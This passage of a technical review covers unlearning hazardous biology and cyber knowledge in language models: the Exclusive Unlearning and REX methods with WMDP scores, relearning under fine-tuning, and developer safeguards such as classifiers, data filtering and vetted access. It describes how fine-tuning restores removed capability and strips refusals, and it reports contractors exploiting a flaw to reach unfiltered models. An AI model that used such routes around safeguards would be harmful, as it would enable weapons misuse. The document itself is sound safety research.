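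Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found a similar head start in relearning after a much more thorough loss of the original ability. They trained speech-recognition models of 109 million parameters on one language, then switched abruptly to another. In the main example, which switched from German to French, German accuracy fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates, about the same as with scrambled audio. After the models had fully learned French, they relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had only heard French. The remaining traces of German were mostly in the lowest layers, and the advantage shrank when the researchers swapped those layers with ones from a French-only model.

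A head start of 14% to 18% is small, and continued pretraining would be an excellent remedy if hazardous knowledge faded this thoroughly, but getting it to fade is difficult. The speech models stopped processing German altogether, and they had trained on it for only 8,400 updates. Zhou's facts came from brief fine-tuning, so they may have been easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, yet they were only partly forgotten. The one recipe that brought forgetting close to complete also ruined the model, raising its perplexity on the training text to about 1,900.

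No published experiment appears to have trained a released model on billions of tokens of filtered general text and then run a relearning attack for hazardous knowledge. Current evidence suggests that a short run of such training would leave the hazardous capability almost intact.

### Forgetting everything outside one field

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, supply the signal that filtered text lacks. Their method, published in April 2026, needs no examples of the hazard. The developer specifies what to keep, such as medical question answering, and trains the model to forget the rest. The loss is

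$$L(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first term pushes the model's predictions towards the uniform distribution on text the model generates, which serves as a sample of everything it can do. This is a form of entropy maximisation with no forget set. The second term is ordinary training on the field to keep, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. When the model's predictions for a prompt are close to uniform, the system returns a fixed refusal.

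Sasaki and colleagues tested Exclusive Unlearning on four Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The original models complied with 10% to 53% of harmful requests disguised by jailbreak prompts. Exclusive Unlearning with medicine as the retained field reduced this to at most 0.3%. Ordinary unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples left the rate between 21% and 42%, because it did not generalise well to the disguised requests.

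The continued training removes most of what makes a general model useful. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model kept nearly all of its medical ability, but its MMLU score fell from 44.2% to 23.1%, about the level of guessing, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.3% to 0.4%. The method could suit a medical chatbot but not a general assistant.

Sasaki and colleagues also fine-tuned a treated model on 400 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and its compliance with harmful requests rose to about 40%. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without erasing them, and recommend it only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards. The result shows that damaging a model's abilities very broadly doesn't guarantee that the treatment will withstand fine-tuning, but because the test measured only compliance, it doesn't show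 how much specialist knowledge returned.

### How REX works

Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) in October 2026. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which have separate parts that a developer can delete.

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. If $x$ is the token's activation, the router computes a score for every expert, $r(x) = W_r x$, and the layer's output is

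$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(r(x))} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i$ is expert $i$, $g_i$ is its weight in the sum, and TopK selects the $K$ experts with the highest scores. The Qwen3.5 model in the study has 40 layers with 256 experts each. In each layer, the router picks eight experts for each token, and every token also passes through one shared expert.

Experts don't divide neatly into subjects, so deleting the ones that hazardous text uses would also remove general abilities. REX first tries to create a division:

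1. Add new experts. The developer runs hazardous and general text through the model and counts how often the router picks each expert. In every layer, the developer copies the eight experts whose use rises most on hazardous text, then scales the originals down (by half, for Qwen3.5 and biology).
2. Relocate. The developer trains on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts and the router. General text can change only the old experts and the router, and it can't use the new experts at all.
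3. Delete the new experts.
4. Clean up. RMU suppresses the hazardous knowledge that remains in a few early layers.

Two additional losses steer the router during relocation. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of routing weight that goes to the new experts. For Qwen3.5 and biology, one loss is

$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} 6\,\max(0,\ 0.75 - \bar z) & \text{on hazardous text} \\ \max(0,\ \bar z - 0.02) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

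One loss pushes the new experts' share of the routing weight toward at least 75% on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. The other loss keeps their scores on general text safely below the level at which the router would select them. After relocation, the new experts received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on hazardous biology text in the three models, compared with 17% to 27% before.

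Shilov and colleagues' selective gradient masking confines hazardous knowledge to removable weights, but it has to run from the start of pretraining. REX applies the same idea to a finished model. It shrinks only the weights that the model uses most when processing hazardous text, then retrains them on general text, which makes it similar to the targeted version of UNDO that Roger and others had proposed.

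Jin and colleagues used 273 million tokens to relocate biology in Qwen3.5, 164 million of hazardous text and 109 million of general text. In this case, they set the new experts' learning rate to zero, so the new experts remained almost exact copies of old ones. The hazardous text therefore trained only the router. "Relocation" here means that the router learns to send hazardous text to the copies, while training on general text changes the originals.

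### Results on Qwen3.5

| Qwen3.5, biology | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| After relocation, new experts attached | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| After the RMU clean-up | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Cleaned model, new experts reattached | 80.8% | 80.1% |

REX brought the WMDP score close to chance and lowered the MMLU score by about five points. Most of that loss was in subjects related to the hazard. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects and from 81.7% to 79.0% on the others. A separately tuned RMU model, the best of nine unlearning methods in this test, scored 44.1% on WMDP and lost nothing on MMLU.

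Jin and colleagues then put the new experts back, fine-tuned the whole model on the 250 million tokens of instruction data, and deleted the experts again. The resulting model scored 42.8% on WMDP. After the same fine-tuning, the RMU model scored 78.3%, close to the original model's score. Always picking the longest answer would beat 42.8%, so a model that knew very little about the subject could score 42.8% but not 78.3%.

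The developer can still attach the deleted experts for vetted users. But the experts are as sensitive as the original model, because anyone who has them and the released model can restore a score of about 80%.

### What each step contributes

Deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP score by 18.9 points, and the RMU clean-up lowered it by another 30.5. Most of the initial drop therefore came from RMU, whose effects fine-tuning is known to reverse. RMU alone, with the same settings, brought the original model down to 41.6%, so adding relocation and deletion lowered the score by about nine more points before any fine-tuning.

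The choice of which experts to delete matters. In Intern-S2, deleting eight old experts per layer at random left the score at 78.9% on average, almost unchanged from 79.4%, while deleting the new ones lowered it to 64.3%. The details of relocation matter less. This table gives the Intern-S2 scores after deletion but before the clean-up, for versions that leave out parts of the method.

| Version of relocation | WMDP biology |
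|---|---|
| Full method | 64.3% |
| General text can use the new experts | 65.9% |
| No steering of the router | 70.2% |
| Neither addition, only the rule on which text changes which experts | 68.4% |

The two additions together account for only four points. With 1,273 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so the difference between the top two rows could be due to chance. Steering the router appears to be the more useful addition.

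Jin and colleagues argue that the hazardous knowledge is stored in the new experts, because reattaching them raises the cleaned model's score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But before the clean-up, the same experts made a difference of only 18.9 points. RMU distorts the old experts in three early layers, and the reattached experts probably give hazardous text a way around the distortion. If so, much of the biological knowledge is still in the weights the developer releases. A researcher could check this by reattaching the new experts in those three layers only.

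### Fine-tuning by an outside user

The 42.8% result applies to fine-tuning by the developer, who can attach the new experts so that changes related to the hazard go mostly into weights that will be deleted. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts. Jin and colleagues tested this case in an ablation by fine-tuning the cleaned model without reattaching the experts, and the Qwen3.5 biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%.

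The next table gives WMDP scores for all three models. The last three columns follow the same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning.

| Model and subject | Original | REX before fine-tuning | REX, experts attached, then deleted | REX, experts already deleted | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 82.0% |
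| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 35.9% | 40.6% |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9% | 26.3% | 29.8% | 35.9% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8% | 29.4% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

With the experts already deleted, REX still did better than RMU in five of the six cases, but the advantage ranged from about 17 points to none. After fine-tuning, the biology scores for Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 were almost exactly the same as after deletion alone (62.9% and 64.3%), as though fine-tuning had undone only the RMU clean-up. Gemma 4 didn't follow this pattern, since deletion alone had left it at 70.2%.

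Jin and colleagues describe REX as the only method they tested that preserves forgetting under later training. Their evidence supports this well for a developer's own post-training. That alone is valuable, because post-training an unlearned base model normally brings the hazard back. The evidence is much weaker for models that other people will fine-tune. The researchers did not fine-tune the 42.8% model a second time without its experts, as an outside user would, so nobody knows how far its score would rise.

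All of these figures come from harmless fine-tuning, and the REX paper includes no deliberate relearning attack in its main experiments or its appendix. The instruction data left out life science, and every run used the same learning rate, 0.000002, and a single random seed. A higher learning rate might bring back more of the removed capability, as it did in Rosati and colleagues' tests of TAR.

The rise to 63.0% differs clearly from the result for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, whose hazardous scores did not change after harmless fine-tuning. The two studies used different models and texts, but a 31-point rise after training on text without any life science is strong evidence of latent capability.

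REX still looks better than UNDO did in its Gemma 2 2B test, where UNDO used a similar amount of text, also lowered the MMLU score by about five points, and had no clear lead over other methods. But that test included seven deliberate attacks, and REX has not been tested against any. An attack as long as O'Brien and colleagues' would process roughly as many tokens as the relocation step.

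## What developers report doing

No developer appears to have reported rewinding, distilling or retraining a model because a test found a hazardous capability in it. The public accounts of Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss, and Reflection AI's Beam describe distillation to combine skills, filtering data before training, and limits on who can use a finished model.

### The response to Claude Opus 4

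In 2025 Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 produced a result that might have prompted a remedy. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reports that the group with only the internet scored 25% on average, while the group that also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. In its analysis, Anthropic put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times. All the participants made critical errors, but the result was too close to the limit for Anthropic to rule out that the model needed stronger protection.

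Anthropic responded by adding protections around the model. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the main one is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read prompts and answers in real time and block those that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic also tightened the security of the weights. It called these measures a precaution and said it might switch them off if further testing showed that the model didn't need them. When a test result is this uncertain, a developer can justify a measure it can switch off much more easily than months of retraining.

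In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists the safeguards it uses for its more capable models. They include classifiers, security measures, vetting users who need exemptions, paying outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new way around the classifiers, and watching black markets for such methods. The list doesn't mention removing knowledge from the weights, though Anthropic redacted one item.

Developers may also do things they don't publish. Stella Biderman, a co-author of O'Brien's, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies avoid revealing how they pretrain their models, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright. A developer that had retrained a model after a bad test result would have the same reasons not to disclose it.

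### Distillation into a pretrained student

Distillation is common, but often in a form that differs from the remedy in an important way. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one such pipeline in detail. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters and open weights. Reflection AI pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, put it through mid-training, and then trained two specialists, one for reasoning and computer tasks and the other for conversation and safety.

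To combine the specialists, Reflection AI went back to the mid-trained checkpoint and fine-tuned it on both specialists' training examples and on text the specialists had written. This alone did not recover the performance of both, so Reflection AI then used distillation. The student writes its own answers to a set of tasks, and one of the specialists acts as teacher, supplying its probabilities for every token. The loss at each token is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p)$, where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ is the student's. The usual form of distillation instead uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)$ and text from a pretraining set. The specialist in conversation and safety supervises all the safety tasks, and the other supervises mathematics, science and coding. The finished student roughly matches both teachers.

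Beam's student had therefore completed pretraining and mid-training before distillation began, so its weights already contained whatever virology it had learned from those trillions of tokens. Making the specialists unlearn virology before distillation would probably change little, because the student gets feedback only on the answers it writes, and few of the tasks would call on that knowledge. On the safety tasks, it would mostly learn to refuse. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, even a perfectly filtered teacher did not make a student robust if the student started from the original model's weights. The benefit they found for fresh students may therefore not apply to Beam's student.

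DeepSeek's method for V3.2 has the same limitation. Pretraining a small model from random weights on a larger model's probabilities is much closer to the remedy. Google trained Gemma 2 2B, the released model in the UNDO test, roughly this way, though it did so to make a better small model.

### Filtering before training

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight models from August 2025, states that the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The company reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how an attacker might misuse gpt-oss, adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half. This probably removed much less than half of what the model would have learned from them.

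Outsiders cannot easily tell what the filter achieved. One researcher compared the released model with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and found no substantial drop on any biology task, including virology questions on which a good filter should have lowered scores. OpenAI could show the filter's effect by publishing the scores of a matching unfiltered model, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their own filtered models.

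Other accounts are less specific. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card mentions filters for personal information and classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and Anthropic describes the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in much the same way. Either company may filter out weapons knowledge without saying so. Reflection AI filtered out duplicates, personal data and sexual content for Beam, and left filtering for individual kinds of harm to future work.

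Anthropic has published one experiment on the subject. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the other on data without CBRN material. Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to chance, with no significant loss on general benchmarks. This is weak evidence about frontier models, because both scores are lower than a model would get on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer, and Chen and colleagues left relearning attacks to future work. They also do not say that Anthropic trained any released Claude model this way.

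Chen and colleagues' most useful result may be that a filter can do well on test documents and still fail in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate classifier on documents written for testing, but it was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data, so they tried it as a second check after a small classifier. The resulting model scored slightly higher on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, than one trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier alone worked better. A developer that retrains on filtered data therefore needs to try the filter on small models first.

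Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, later explained why the company decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about weapons had little effect on what the models could do. Removing more gave mixed results, and thorough filtering would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expects filtering to matter less as models get better at looking things up, a weakness that O'Brien and colleagues had already seen in their filtered models.

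A researcher who worked on O'Brien and colleagues' study wanted more evidence before accepting this. Wei had not said how carefully Anthropic had filtered the data, whether it had run full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, or whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. In the O'Brien project, replacing the removed documents with more general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. These are fair questions, and Anthropic hasn't published the experiments that would answer them. Still, the O'Brien models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, while Anthropic has to worry about a far more capable model that can search the web and work on a task for hours.

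Another participant in the discussion said that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for stronger protections. If so, the filtering did not achieve its purpose, and Anthropic turned to classifiers instead of filtering more heavily and retraining.

### Restricting access to a closed model

Leaving a capability in place lets a developer offer it to selected users. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 is available to everyone, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by distillation. Mythos 5 lifts some of these restrictions for vetted users, at first for organisations that defend important software.

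The same knowledge is often both useful and dangerous. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The model beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same skill. Because the model apparently relies on general biological reasoning, it would be difficult to find training documents whose removal would prevent the dangerous use but not the medical one.

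According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, life scientists and security teams can each apply through a verification programme, and approved organisations get the same underlying model as users of Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions. Anthropic can also lift restrictions one subject at a time. Its plans for Mythos 5 included giving biologists a version with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. OpenAI also has a programme for vetted users, but it offers a separate model. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced this model, which is built for biology and drug discovery. Eligible organisations anywhere have been able to use it since September.

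A developer could remove the capability from the public model and still serve these users by keeping the original for them, or by using a method such as GRAM or REX that puts the knowledge in a detachable part. The researcher who questioned Wei's account suggested pretraining on filtered data, then making a copy after mid-training and teaching it the withheld material for registered biologists. But all of these options require training, testing and running more than one version, whereas a developer using classifiers trains one model and changes the rules for each customer.

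Classifiers are also quicker to correct. Anthropic aims to respond to a newly discovered way around them within days or weeks, whereas fully retraining a large model could take months. If a model can find hazardous information online, the developer needs to monitor the model even after removing the knowledge from its weights, and removal adds less once that monitoring works well.

These protections use extra compute on every request, and they block harmless requests as well as harmful ones. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, so ordinary users lost much of what the new model could do in those subjects. A clumsy attempt at unlearning might have had the same effect, but Anthropic can narrow the block later without retraining the main model.

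A more serious weakness is that access controls protect only the routes where the developer applies them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low. A few contractors also exploited a flaw there to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no classifier blocking biological material. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it, but a model without the hazardous capability would have been safer on those platforms.

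The exemptions increase the number of people who could misuse the model or lose control of an account. By February 2026, one life sciences company was allowed up to 10,000 exempt users, and a few hundred other users had exemptions, not counting a separate service for people with US security clearances. Theft is another risk, because a thief who copied the weights would get the full capability without any classifiers. Anthropic believes its security would stop most attackers, but it does not claim this for sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

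### Released weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives every user the same access that someone who stole them would have. The developer can publish a classifier along with the model, but users can run the model without it. The developer also can't tell a vaccine researcher from anyone else who downloads the files. To limit what users can do, it has to change the model before release or not publish it.

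OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss and also studied malicious fine-tuning, in which an adversary trains the released model to stop refusing and then uses it for harm. For open-weight models, testing this is more informative than measuring how often the model refuses, because attackers can train the model themselves.

Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over several kinds of harm and several turns of conversation. Beam's safety training may be harder to undo than Zephyr-7B's refusal training, which fine-tuning on ten harmless examples mostly removed. But the reported rate is for the model as released, before any further fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence of what someone with the weights could make Beam do.
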